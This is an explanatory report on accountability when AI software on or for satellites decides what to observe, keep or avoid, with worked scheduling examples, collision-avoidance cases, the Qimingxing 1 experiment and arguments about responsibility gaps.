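# Accountability for autonomous prioritisation decisions by AI systems in orbit

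## What a satellite decides for itself

Earth-observation satellites collect more imagery than they can send to the ground, and those in low orbit have only short periods of radio contact. A person or software has to choose what each satellite observes, which images it keeps and whose request comes first. On most satellites, people on the ground still make those choices. Engineers have long experimented with onboard software that makes some of them, and in 2025 and 2026 several teams flew versions built on machine learning.

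Accountability for such a choice means the duty to explain it to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences. It matters most when the choice affects safety, security or relations between states. If a satellite photographs a naval harbour instead of a ship in distress, the shipowner or the rescue service may reasonably want to know why. A useful answer has to separate what the software chose from what people had already chosen for it, and that division varies between satellites.

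Tasking means telling a satellite what to observe or do, and when. A prioritisation decision is a choice of which request, target, message or manoeuvre comes first when the satellite cannot handle them all. Onboard autonomy means software on the satellite chooses and carries out actions without a command from the ground for each one.

### Ordinary tasking

Ordinary tasking starts when a customer or an agency requests an image of a certain place within a certain time. Planners on the ground work out when the satellite will pass over that place, weigh the request against others and write a schedule. A ground station transmits the schedule to the satellite as commands (the uplink). The satellite turns, takes the image and stores it. On a later pass over a ground station, it transmits the image (the downlink), and analysts or ground software work out what the image shows.

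Commanding a small satellite from the ground can be laborious. *A report on the First Technology Demonstration mission of the Little UV Camera* (2026) describes how an operator ran an ultraviolet camera through a ground station in Jablonec, Slovakia. On one pass, the operator sent commands to stop the satellite tumbling and to set its pointing direction. On the next, the operator checked that the satellite was stable enough, started the pointing manoeuvre, and repeatedly queried the pointing error until it was acceptable. The operator also had to switch on the camera and trigger the exposure by manual command, and the whole sequence took at least three passes. The team did not commission a command scheduler on the spacecraft until March 2026, after which the operator no longer had to command every downlink by hand.

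A scheduler of this kind is automated but makes no prioritisation decision. A person has already settled what will happen and in what order, and the satellite executes the list. Onboard autonomy begins when the list leaves the satellite a choice, as in "take this image unless there is cloud". So far, mostly the later decisions have moved on board, namely whether to take a planned image and what to send down afterwards. Scheduling is starting to move on board too, although the requests still come from people. SatNews' *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance* (2026), dated 5 November, reports a demonstration by Ubotica, an Irish company that builds computing payloads for satellites.

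### Four kinds of choice

"The satellite decided" can refer to quite different things, and the differences matter for what anyone can reconstruct later.

Software on at least one mission already routinely chooses where to look. The Japanese space agency JAXA uses a camera on its GOSAT-2 satellite to spot cloud ahead, then aims the main instrument, a spectrometer that measures greenhouse gases, at the gaps. When the software skips an observation, there is no image, so nobody can later inspect what the satellite would have seen.

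Software may also choose what to keep and what to send first. Among the early examples in *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (2026) are Phi-Sat-1, which discarded cloudy images on board, and Kodan, a system that selected high-value samples. A more recent design goes much further. *Fast Instinct, Slow Reason* (2026) presents CORVUS, a system for tracking moving objects in satellite video, which sends down a summary of a few hundred bytes for each sequence and a video clip only if the software has flagged the sequence. For *N* sequences, of which a fraction *p* is flagged, the volume sent down is

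$$B = N\,(s_{\text{summary}} + p \cdot s_{\text{clip}})$$

where the two *s* terms are the sizes of a summary and a clip. The saving is large, since a summary comes to less than one part in 5,000 of a single uncompressed frame. But the flag also determines what people on the ground will ever see. If the software overlooks a vessel, the ground receives a short summary and no footage in which an analyst might notice the mistake.

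A third choice is whom to serve when several parties want the same satellite at the same time. This is common on shared satellites. The American company Loft Orbital, for example, sells access to spacecraft it runs. According to the Polish technology outlet Spider's Web, in *Powiesz satelicie, czego szukać. On sam przeczesze Ziemię* (2026), its customers can place instruments on board, use existing sensors or run their own software without building a satellite. Here the satellite may turn down a customer with a contract, not just skip a patch of cloudy ground.

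Finally, software may choose when to move the satellite. Changing its orbit, for example to avoid a collision, is more serious than turning it to point a camera, because an orbit change uses propellant and puts the satellite where other operators may not expect it. The flight tests described below involved only turning.

### Rules, learned models and where they run

The software behind any of these choices can be a fixed rule, which an engineer writes explicitly, or a learned model. Spectral angle mapping is a fixed rule. It treats the light recorded in a pixel, band by band, as a vector and measures the angle between that vector and a reference vector for, say, burning vegetation. A small angle counts as a match. A learned model, such as a convolutional neural network, gets its behaviour from training examples, which are used to adjust a large set of internal numbers until the model's outputs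 fit the examples. These numbers are called weights, but they are different from the priority weights discussed later. An investigator can read the fixed rule and see why a pixel passed. With the network, the investigator can rerun the same input with the same weights and get the same output, but this does not by itself explain why the network produced it.

Many systems combine learned components with rules, so it helps to ask which parts were learned. A network may only label a scene as cloudy, and a one-line rule then cancels the image. The planner can also be learned. *Learning-Based Planning for Improving Science Return of Earth Observation Satellites* (2025) compares learned planners with several simpler methods.

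A learned model can also change after launch. Joukhadar (2026), in *Flight Demonstration of On Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT*, describes a cloud-detection network that engineers trained on Earth and then adapted in flight on a nanosatellite. The team sent up a limited number of labels and the satellite adjusted the network on board, so the team didn't have to downlink training images or uplink a new version. The network that makes a choice in the satellite's second year may therefore differ from the one engineers tested before launch.

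AI on a satellite differs from AI on the ground that acts on satellites, because nobody can intervene in an onboard choice during a contact gap, the time in which a satellite has no link to its operator. *SatMend* (2026) describes ground-based agents, built on large language models, that diagnose and repair faulty software across a constellation. They can read code, edit it and test a candidate repair with no link to any spacecraft, but they need contact to run diagnostics on the target, send recovery commands or collect confirmation that a repair has arrived. These agents also set priorities, as their instructions allow them to put a maintenance prerequisite first when the evidence justifies it, but a person can intervene before their output reaches the uplink.

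In CORVUS, the ground compiles the information the satellite needs into a package of 244 to 332 kibibytes, compared with 91 to 112 mebibytes for the detection networks already on board. The satellite then applies the package to every video sequence without waiting for the ground. Each package carries a manifest that lists the tasks it was derived from, along with a hash, a short digital fingerprint that the satellite verifies before installation. This at least makes it possible to establish which version was in force when the satellite made a given choice.

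### What has flown

The best-documented test is Dynamic Targeting, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). It first flew in mid-July 2025 on CogniSAT-6, a briefcase-sized satellite launched in March 2024. According to NASA, clouds block the view of optical satellites as much as two-thirds of the time, and the test was meant to keep the satellite from wasting storage on them. The software examined the scene about 500 kilometres ahead. If it found clear sky, the satellite took the image when it passed overhead, and if it found cloud, the satellite cancelled the image.

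Speed was the hard part. In a paper written before the flight, Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025), in *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft*, set out the arithmetic: at an altitude of 500 kilometres and a ground speed of about 7.5 kilometres per second, a camera tilted 45 degrees forward sees a place some 74 seconds before the satellite is above it. Tilts of 40 to 50 degrees give between 60 and 90 seconds. Five things have to happen in that time:

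1. The camera takes the lookahead image and transfers it to the processor.
2. The software prepares the image and analyses it.
3. The software turns the result into pointing commands and instrument settings.
4. The satellite swings round to its new direction.
5. The camera takes the final image, and the software analyses it for downlink.

CogniSAT-6 has one camera, so the satellite had to tilt forward to look ahead and then swing back to take the final image. Reading out an image could take minutes in normal operations, so the team considered sampling only some of the pixels or colour bands. They also planned to start the swing back before the analysis had finished. The preparations covered both neural networks and fixed spectral methods. For the July flight, NASA describes an algorithm trained to identify clouds, with separate planning software that worked out where to point. The whole sequence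 took less than 90 seconds, without human involvement.

But people had settled nearly everything else. JPL developed the targeting software, Ubotica supplied the payload and its processor, and the British company Open Cosmos built and operates the satellite. The software only had to assess cloud and choose where to point as a result. Tests on storms, wildfires and volcanic eruptions were to come later. *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025) points out that highly agile sensors are rare, so operators cannot load the method onto just any satellite.

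NAVI-Orbital, which JPL developed with Loft Orbital, ran on Loft's YAM-9 satellite on 16 April 2026. Juan Delfa Victoria and colleagues, in *NAVI-Orbital* (2026), call this the first in-orbit demonstration, to their knowledge, of a vision-language model working entirely on board. Such a model converts patches of an image and a written instruction into numerical units called tokens, processes them together, and generates a text answer one token at a time. The team used Gemma 3, a Google DeepMind model small enough to run on a laptop. It classified and described each scene the camera captured and answered an operator's follow-up questions. Test requests included places where nature meets built-up land, and infrastructure near railway hubs.

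For accountability, the important change is how an operator gives such a satellite a new job. Previously, according to the researchers quoted by ScienceAlert, teaching a satellite to recognise a new feature meant writing command sequences, revalidating the onboard software and sending up new program files. With NAVI-Orbital, it means editing a prompt. The researchers present this as an advantage because people without training in command sequences can now write tasks. But revalidation also meant that somebody checked the change before it took effect, and editing a prompt does not require that check.

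The reported accuracy of 88.16% comes from a test on the ground, in which the model sorted 7,960 benchmark images into broad categories such as beach, mountain and residential area. In orbit, the system had processed only two live captures when ScienceAlert reported on it in July 2026, too few to establish an accuracy rate for images from the satellite's camera. The team had not fine-tuned the model for that camera or tested it with hostile prompts, and they ask readers to take the work as "a feasibility result rather than as a robustness characterization".

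Loft Orbital's plans go well beyond this. Its spokeswoman described to ScienceAlert satellites that would watch a coastline for oil spills or flag new construction near a border, and report back only when something met the criteria. She said defence was one of the uses. Google's *Inside the Gemmaverse*, a developer's brief account of its own product, also lists teams at NASA, Satlyt and Starcloud that run Gemma models in orbit to analyse images, save downlink capacity and route messages between satellites.

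The third test concerned the satellite's own steering. On 28 July 2026, the US Air Force Research Laboratory announced that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a CubeSat, a small satellite of standard dimensions, within a single orbit and without human intervention (AFRL, 2026). The laboratory had trained the network by reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that bring the system closer to its goal, and had tested it in simulation before the flight. The announcement describes the flight as a shift from AI that manages sensors to AI that commands a critical function of the spacecraft.

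The flight also carried two kinds of safety software. "Watchdogs" detect when the network is approaching a situation that nobody has verified and hand control to a backup. "Guardrails" monitor the satellite and the network's outputs, and step in near preset safety limits. They are a form of runtime checker, software that tests each proposed action against fixed rules before the satellite carries it out. On this flight, both ran in "shadow mode", showing how they would have responded while the network kept control, so the flight did not show them stopping a bad command. The announcement, which comes from AFRL's own public affairs office, gives no pointing error or flight date.

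All three systems are narrow. One distinguished cloud from clear sky, another described scenes it was given, and the network on the CubeSat turned the spacecraft. None of them had to rank requests from rival parties, although Ubotica's onboard scheduling is a step towards that. So is a JPL project called Federated Autonomous Measurement, in which a leading satellite passes its findings to following satellites, which can take a closer look. Loft Orbital (2026) announced in June that it would host JPL software for the project. If the satellites belong to different operators, different people may be responsible for detecting something and for acting on it.

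### Scheduling as a formula

Most of these choices have a common mathematical core. Suppose that *R* is the set of all requests. Each request *i* has a weight *wᵢ*, which expresses how much it matters, and a chance of success *pᵢ*, for example the probability that the sky will be clear. It takes time *tᵢ*, energy *eᵢ* and storage *mᵢ*. The scheduler looks for the subset *S* with the greatest expected value that fits within the available time *T*, energy *E* and storage *M*:

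$$\max_{S \subseteq R} \sum_{i \in S} w_i\,p_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in S} t_i \le T, \quad \sum_{i \in S} e_i \le E, \quad \sum_{i \in S} m_i \le M$$

This is a simplification, because the satellite has to turn from one target to the next, so the time for each observation depends on the one before it. *Learning-Based Planning* similarly describes the aim of Dynamic Targeting as sampling as many high-value targets as possible within energy limits.

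Take a pass with time for two observations and three requests of equal length. Energy and storage are sufficient for any two.

| Request | Weight | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval harbour | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Wildfire | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Ship in distress | 6 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The harbour and the wildfire score 6.6, the harbour and the ship 6.0, and the wildfire and the ship 5.4. The scheduler therefore picks the harbour and the wildfire and drops the ship, although the ship has the highest weight of the three. The harbour has the lowest weight, but it scores well because the sky above it is clear.

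If the ship's weight rises from 6 to 8, its score becomes 3.2, the harbour and the ship together reach 6.8, and the scheduler drops the wildfire instead. The switch comes at a weight of 7.5, where the ship and the wildfire tie at 3.0. The software is the same in both runs. People set the weights, and whoever chose 6 rather than 8 decided which emergency the satellite would not observe, perhaps months before either one began.

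The same cloud detector could serve satellites with opposite priorities, depending on the weights given to what it detects. *Learning-Based Planning* describes applications in which a storm-observing satellite gives high priority to certain clouds, and others in which a satellite that needs a view of the ground gives priority to clear sky.

The chance of success, however, may come from a learned model. Suppose the ship's weight stays at 6 but the cloud detector puts its chance at 0.55 instead of 0.4. The ship's score rises to 3.3 and it displaces the wildfire. An error of that size in the cloud forecast would therefore change who gets served, even if every human setting stayed the same. Anyone who later asks why the satellite skipped the ship needs to know the weight, the chance of success, and where each came from.

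The search method can also matter. Many existing planners are "greedy", meaning they take the option with the highest immediate reward that fits within the limits. With three equally long observations, this gives the same result as checking every combination. But if the harbour took up the whole pass, a greedy planner would choose it first, for a reward of 3.6, and have no time left, while a full search would find that the wildfire and the ship together are worth 5.4. Whether the satellite observes the ship then depends on an engineer's choice of algorithm, which may have been made mainly to save computing power.

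An operator who thinks a distress call should never be passed over for a target with better weather can require every schedule to include the ship, instead of searching for a high enough weight. With the original numbers, the satellite then observes the harbour and the ship but not the wildfire, for a total of 6.0, compared with 6.6 without the rule.

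## How a priority choice can do harm

A priority choice can do harm when a satellite fails to take an image or deletes one that somebody needed. Leaving a wildfire out of the schedule does little harm if a fire crew has already seen the smoke, but perhaps a great deal if nobody else was watching. A satellite may also send down a false report or act wrongly, for instance by moving into the path of another spacecraft. Even when the software works as intended, another state may read its choice of target as hostile interest.

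In the real cases below, the documented harm is mostly modest: some propellant used, a public quarrel, and several days without imagery. The larger harms are ones people fear could happen.

### The OneWeb and Starlink dispute

On 25 March 2021 a Soyuz rocket launched 36 satellites for OneWeb, a company building an internet constellation. One of them, OneWeb-0178, was still climbing to its working orbit when the US Space Force's 18th Space Control Squadron, which tracks objects in space, warned of a close approach. The squadron projected that the satellite would pass within about 60 metres of Starlink-1546 on 3 April, with a 1.3% chance of collision. Satellites in Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, can plan and carry out avoidance manoeuvres on their own.

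OneWeb moved its satellite and nothing collided. The companies then argued in public about why SpaceX had switched off the automatic avoidance system on Starlink-1546. According to SpaceNews, OneWeb's head of government affairs, Chris McLaughlin, told The Verge that SpaceX disabled the system so that OneWeb could manoeuvre safely. He later told The Wall Street Journal that SpaceX had said it could do nothing to avoid a collision, and so switched the system off.

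SpaceX replied through the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator that licenses communications satellites. In a letter to the FCC, Goldman (2021), SpaceX's director of satellite policy, enclosed a chronology with times in UTC:

- **1 April, 18:26.** OneWeb emails SpaceX about the warning. SpaceX answers within minutes that its satellite can manoeuvre.
- **2 April, 12:20.** OneWeb asks for more detail. SpaceX explains that its satellites move when the chance of a collision exceeds 1 in 100,000, about 12 hours before the closest approach, and that the automatic system is working normally.
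- **2 April, 17:30.** On a call, OneWeb acknowledges that its orbital predictions understate their own uncertainty. SpaceX offers to move its satellite manually, but both sides agree to wait for the next warning message.
- **2 April, 19:15.** On a second call, SpaceX again recommends waiting. OneWeb needs more time to plan a manoeuvre than SpaceX does, so it decides to move its own satellite and asks SpaceX to turn off automatic avoidance. SpaceX does so and confirms it.
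- **2 April, 22:50.** OneWeb emails its manoeuvre plan.
- **3 April, 11:27.** OneWeb-0178 manoeuvres.

The squadron later put the actual miss distance at 1,120 metres, and LeoLabs, a company with its own tracking radars, put it at 1,072.

SpaceX also claimed that OneWeb had offered to retract its statements. OneWeb denied this in its own filing and said it "stands by its story as reported to the press". SpaceNews does not quote OneWeb denying that it asked for the switch-off, and McLaughlin's first version fits SpaceX's account, so OneWeb probably did ask. But the chronology comes from SpaceX, and both companies had something to gain. SpaceX wanted the FCC's permission to lower the orbits of 2,825 satellites. OneWeb opposed this, and a week earlier it had proposed to an FCC commissioner that SpaceX not be allowed to rely solely on its automated system.

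SpaceX's claim that there was no "close call" is right about the outcome, but the risk was less clear when OneWeb had to decide. By SpaceX's own account, the valid warning messages gave a collision probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 while the companies were talking. That is at or above the threshold at which a Starlink satellite moves, although LeoLabs' figures were lower. The squadron's next message, which put the risk below the threshold, arrived only after OneWeb had planned its manoeuvre.

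It made sense to switch the system off because OneWeb had to check its new path against the path it expected Starlink-1546 to follow. If the Starlink satellite had then moved by itself, that check would have been worthless, and two evasive manoeuvres, each sensible on its own, might have brought the satellites closer together. The Independent's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX ‘close call’ crash suddenly becomes much more mysterious* reports McLaughlin's argument that an automated system is not enough, because the other operator may not have one and will not understand what yours is trying to do.

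The only documented harm was a manoeuvre that turned out to be unnecessary. Engineers at both companies knew about the risk and left a good record of timestamped emails and tracking data from two outside bodies. But the public argument centred on a request made in a phone call, and neither company published a recording of the call or a note of it that both had accepted.

An earlier case went worse. In September 2019 the European Space Agency had to move its Aeolus satellite to avoid a Starlink satellite. The agency's director of operations, Rolf Densing, later called this a real close call in which "coordination did not work very well". Automatic avoidance was off then too. According to The Space Review, SpaceX explained that it used the system only on satellites that had reached their operational orbits.

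### False reports

The 1.3% figure was, on SpaceX's account, a false alarm. It came from comparing the two companies' orbital data, and OneWeb's data claimed too much precision. Nobody knows exactly where a satellite will be tomorrow, so a prediction consists of a most likely position and a spread around it. Suppose that *d* is the predicted miss distance, *σ* the spread (taken as equal in all directions across the plane in which the satellites pass), and *R* the combined radius of the two satellites. If *R* is much smaller than *σ*, the probability of a collision is roughly

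$$P_c \approx \frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The table uses invented distances and a combined radius of 5 metres.

| Predicted miss | Spread | Probability of collision |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 500 m | 1 in 20,000 |
| 60 m | 50 m | 1 in 410 |
| 600 m | 500 m | 1 in 41,000 |
| 600 m | 50 m | practically zero |

If the true spread is 500 metres and an operator reports 50, a predicted miss of 60 metres produces a collision probability about fifty times too high. With a predicted miss of 600 metres, the same mistake produces an all-clear when the 2021 threshold would have required a Starlink satellite to move. In both cases, avoidance software could follow its rules perfectly and still do the wrong thing. SpaceX (2026) complains that some operators still publish uncertainties that are too optimistic, and that others publish physically implausible trajectories.

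Software that interprets images on board can produce another kind of false report. Suppose that one of Loft Orbital's proposed border-watching satellites reports construction that isn't there and sends no image. The recipient has only a sentence of text and may have to wait for another pass to check it. The consequences depend on what people do in the meantime, and false missile warnings are the extreme case. Harm from such onboard errors is feared but has not been documented. A false report at least gives someone a reason to check, so the error has a fair chance of being discovered.

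### Automatic avoidance in practice

Starlink satellites now react to much smaller risks than they did in 2021. SpaceX told the FCC in July 2026 that they manoeuvre when the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million. This threshold is about 33 times lower than the one it quoted to OneWeb, and over 300 times lower than the 1 in 10,000 that SpaceX gives as the industry standard. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres, or more than 1,100 a day. After the Aeolus case, SpaceX said that controllers on the ground double-checked the satellites' decisions, but at the present rate it is very unlikely that a person assesses each one.

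The number of manoeuvres has grown quickly. Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* gives 50,666 for one half-year and 144,404 for the next, which ended in May 2025. The count then rose to 148,696 before reaching the latest figure. But these numbers are a poor measure of danger. In *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, de Selding pointed out that SpaceX had also lowered its threshold, so its satellites were moving in situations where they previously would not have. The constellation also grew, from about 6,000 satellites in 2024 to more than 10,000 in June 2026.

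SpaceX has also found a less drastic way to handle the problem of 2021. When another operator's satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, the two companies usually divide responsibility by time. The other operator may act early, and SpaceX is responsible for the final period before the closest approach. They don't have to call each other about every encounter, and SpaceX can still reduce the risk if the other operator fails to. But this requires the operators to communicate. According to SpaceX, Chinese and Russian operators often share neither their predicted trajectories nor their contact details. The Space Review reported that Bill Gerstenmaier, a SpaceX vice president, told a conference panel that the company checks for close approaches to China's space station and gives information to the State Department, "but I don't know what happens after".

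Even if each manoeuvre is sensible, the small risks left over can add up. Hugh Lewis, who studies space sustainability at the University of Birmingham, explained this to Pultarova (2026), in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. He thinks SpaceX is doing an "excellent job", but each manoeuvre only reduces the probability of a collision to about one in a million. If *q* is the risk that remains after each of *n* manoeuvres, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one collision is

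$$P = 1-(1-q)^n \approx 1-e^{-nq}$$

If the typical risk remaining after a manoeuvre, *q*, is one in a million, a million manoeuvres give a 63% chance of at least one collision. If *q* is one in ten million, the chance is less than 10%. Lewis expects Starlink to reach a million manoeuvres as early as June 2027. Tommaso Sgobba of the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety doubts that anyone can calculate these probabilities well, because air drag changes unpredictably with space weather. He says satellites are often "dodging ghosts", which wastes propellant and shortens their lives.

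If a collision happened this way, an investigator might find that every decision had followed the rules. The investigator would then have to establish who had accepted the total risk, which the records of individual manoeuvres could not show.

SpaceX also has to report when its satellites fail to act. In the same six months it counted 22 events in which a satellite did not reduce the risk of a collision as intended. Grouped by the causes SpaceX gives, they were:

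| Cause | Events |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking of the other object | 12 |
| Newly launched objects with too little screening or trajectory data | 5 |
| Outage of Space-Track.org, which delivers the warnings | 3 |
| Other satellite manoeuvring, with missing or inaccurate trajectory data | 2 |

Five of the radar cases involved the same poorly tracked object, RBSP A. SpaceX reports that none of the 22 cases led to a collision. It attributes all of them to someone else's data or service, which may be correct, but SpaceX made that classification itself.

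### The image nobody took

These 22 omissions are public because the FCC had already defined what the satellites should do. It defines an "outage" as any anomaly in which a satellite does not achieve its targeted reduction in risk. Other organisations also track the same objects with their own radars. When an imaging satellite passes over a wildfire without photographing it, there may be no such rule that applies, and nobody else may record the omission.

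A constructed example shows what this does to the evidence. A satellite examines 10,000 scenes, of which 20 contain a fire. The software catches 18 of the fires and misses two, and it raises about 100 false alarms. The satellite sends down only the scenes it has flagged. Analysts can look through these 118 images and work out the precision, the share of alarms that were right:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{18}{18+100} \approx 15\%$$

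They will probably complain about the false alarms, and engineers may make the software stricter. The recall, the share of real fires that the software caught, is another matter:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{18}{18+2} = 90\%$$

The analysts cannot calculate this, because they don't know about the two missed fires. If the stricter software misses five fires instead of two, they may think it has improved, since they receive fewer useless images. Sending down a random 1% of the rejected scenes would hardly help, because it would add about 99 images with only a 2% chance of including either missed fire.

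An omission can occur because a satellite never took an image or because it took one and deleted it. Software that discards cloudy images could mistake thick smoke for cloud and delete a picture of a fire that someone needed to see. The picture existed for a while, so the satellite could have recorded its deletion. If the satellite never pointed its camera at the fire, the schedule might be the only evidence that it had the opportunity.

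Data can also be lost because nobody knew at the time that it would matter. *On-orbit processing technology and verification of Luojia-3 01 satellite* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes onboard processing built around regions of interest. One mode selects them by location, and another by the content of the scene or changes in it. If such a satellite sends down only the part of an image showing a ship it has found, an investigator who later asks whether a second ship was nearby may have no image to check.

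The people harmed by an omission may never learn of it. A crew adrift at sea, for example, has no way of knowing that a satellite passed overhead and photographed a harbour instead. The operator might find out, but only if someone outside reports the disaster and the operator checks the report against the satellite's schedule. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the software misses few events.

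### Qimingxing 1

Other choices cause trouble because people do hear about them. Qimingxing 1, a small Earth-observation satellite developed largely by students in Wuhan, went into orbit on 27 February 2022. Wuhan University (2022) said it would supply data for experiments and teaching. In April 2023 the South China Morning Post's *China scientists carry out ‘rule-breaking’ AI experiment in space* reported that researchers had let an AI direct the satellite for 24 hours without any human order or intervention. The team, led by Wang Mi, wanted to see what the AI would do on its own. It ordered the satellite to look more closely at a few places, including Patna, an Indian city on the Ganges. The Japanese port of Osaka also ranked high on its list.

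The AI in this experiment, however, ran on the ground, so people could in principle have stopped its orders before they reached the satellite. It also controlled only where the camera pointed, not the satellite's orbit, a distinction the astronomer Jonathan McDowell stressed in Gizmodo's *Chinese Satellite Goes on Inexplicable Sightseeing Tour*.

The suggestion that the targets were chosen for military reasons came from the press. The South China Morning Post noted that Patna is home to the Bihar Regiment, which fought Chinese troops in the disputed Galwan Valley in 2020, and that US Navy ships sometimes visit Osaka. It did not attribute either observation to the researchers. Patna and Osaka are also large cities, which a planner might choose for many other reasons. But the suspicion had some basis, because the same researchers had suggested that an AI-controlled satellite could alert the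 military and national security agencies to unusual objects or activity.

Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Semantic Description Driven Autonomous Mission Planning Method for QMX-1*, almost certainly describe the same work, since the journal, the satellite and Wang Mi all match. They wanted to use the time when the satellite sat idle because no user had requested an image. They analysed the characteristics of possible targets and the kind of imagery each one needs, and used this to build a worldwide database of targets. They then built a planning model that picks out the high-value ones. According to the newspaper, the planning also took account of cloud, camera angles and how far the satellite could turn.

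This is close to the scheduling formula described earlier, with a database in place of customers' requests. The software therefore probably chose Patna because the city had a high value in the database and was convenient to photograph that day. The abstract explains how the software chose in general, but it does not say what value any city had or who assigned it. It also does not mention Patna, Osaka or the 24 hours, so the reason for choosing these two cities remains unexplained. McDowell wondered whether the software was AI at all or "just a regular computer program".

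The South China Morning Post wrote only that no explanation was given for the choices. Gizmodo, citing that report, made the stronger claim that the reasons had "eluded the researchers". The team may have been able to explain every target but left the explanations out of the paper.

Neither outlet reports a protest from India or Japan, or any damage. The feared harm is that a government might mistake a planner's choice for a decision by Beijing and respond to it. The researchers were in the best position to prevent this. Their software ran on the ground, where storage is inexpensive, so they could have kept every candidate target's score and published those for Patna and Osaka.

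### When a government decides

People also decide who gets satellite imagery, sometimes with more serious effects. In March 2025 Ukrainian users lost access to images from the American company Maxar that they had received through Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery (GEGD), a US government programme that supplies commercial satellite imagery. No scheduling software was involved. Militarnyi's *Maxar Cuts Off Ukraine’s Access To Satellite Imagery* first reported this, citing anonymous users.

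Those users first received a poor explanation. Notices told them that Maxar had blocked their accounts "due to an administrative request" and that they should reset their passwords to regain access, according to Euromaidan Press' *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data* (2025). Maxar gave a better explanation on 7 March, saying that the US government had decided to suspend the accounts, Arab News reported. The company referred further questions to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which confirmed the suspension and cited the administration's directive on support to Ukraine. President Donald Trump had halted intelligence sharing with the country. On 12 March, users said that access was returning, a day after the US lifted its restrictions following talks with Ukraine, according to Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical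 access to Ukraine* (2025).

The documented loss of access lasted at least five days, but these reports do not show how it affected Ukraine on the battlefield. The users knew at once that something was wrong because their accounts stopped working. They could also trace the decision from the company to an agency and then to the president, although nobody named the official who ordered the accounts blocked. Militarnyi wrote that the ban had come through the State Department.

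Planet Labs, another American imagery company, told its customers by email that it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the US government's request, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Planet Labs suspends access to Iran satellite imagery indefinitely at U.S. request*. Its customers therefore know which images they are missing and whom to ask. But if onboard software skips a customer's request for a week, the customer may assume that bad weather was the reason.

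## Whether anyone is responsible for a machine's choice

In the earlier example of a pass with three requests, the scheduler chose the naval harbour and the wildfire and dropped the ship in distress. Suppose rescuers reach the ship two days late and find that a sailor has died. The satellite belongs to a company in one country and went up on a rocket from another. A software firm wrote the scheduler, another developer trained the cloud model, and a planner at the company set the weights. The sailor's family wants to know who is responsible. That question can mean several things, and a different party may be responsible in each sense.

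### Five meanings of "responsible"

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, distinguishes moral responsibility, which concerns praise and blame, from merely causing something. If a scientist drops a tube of poison because a fly gets into her eye, she causes the deaths that follow, but she isn't to blame for them as she would be if she had dropped it on purpose. The cloud model likewise helped to push the ship off the schedule, but if 0.4 was a fair estimate of the chance of clear sky, its developer did nothing wrong. The planner may have done something wrong if she knew that distress requests would come in and never checked how a weight of 6 would affect them.

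Attribution is the legal step of treating conduct as that of a particular state or person. The planner worked for the company, so her choice will normally count as the company's. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty also ties the company's activities in space to a state.

State responsibility arises only if a state has breached one of its obligations. The company's home state is probably not in breach just because a satellite photographed a harbour instead of a ship. It might be in breach if it had never supervised the company.

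Liability is a duty to compensate for damage, and it can exist even if nobody broke a rule. *The Normative Challenges of AI in Outer Space* (Pagallo, Bassi and Durante, 2023) explains that the treaty makes states responsible for their national activities in space and, separately, makes launching States liable for damage their space objects cause. The country the rocket launched from is a launching State, even if its officials never knew about the weights. Here the satellite damaged nothing, so the family probably has no claim under the treaty. The rescue service may have one under its contract with the company.

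Accountability, the duty to explain the decision and bear the consequences, falls first on the company because it holds the schedule. The company is accountable even if all its employees acted reasonably. The rescue service can demand an explanation because it made the request, but it is less clear whether the family can.

### The argument for a gap

The claim that sometimes nobody is to blame goes back to 2004, when Matthias described in *The responsibility gap* how people usually divide blame for machines. The operator is responsible if the machine works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't. He thinks this is fair because the operating manual tells operators what the machine will do, which gives them control over it. A machine that keeps learning after delivery disrupts this arrangement.

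Matthias gives the example of a rover on Mars that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. It then drives into a hole, although the operator did not command it to. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover gathered the misleading records on Mars, long after he had handed over the program. Matthias also lists autonomous space vehicles among the machines that operate where their designers cannot observe them, so a designer may learn of a fault only much later.

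In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to war. He imagined an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the buyers that this could happen, and in any case they can't control a system that learns and chooses for itself. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer ordered the aircraft into battle but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because justice in war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

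As applied to the ship, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if that person could control it and foresee it.
2. Nobody controlled or foresaw the satellite's choice to drop this ship.
3. So nobody is to blame for it.

Sparrow would probably not apply his argument to today's satellites. He thinks existing autonomous weapons are still comparable to long-range artillery, whose users are responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. His argument concerns machines with something like their own beliefs and values, and a scheduler that adds up three scores is far from that. Matthias's version requires only a machine that learns, so it is more relevant here.

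### Control and foresight

The handbook chapter disputes the first premise with the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car at that moment, but she knew the risk, was able to weigh it, and drove anyway. The chapter argues that this is enough to make her responsible. Similarly, the company could not stop the satellite during the contact gap, but it knew this would be the case when it sent up the scheduler.

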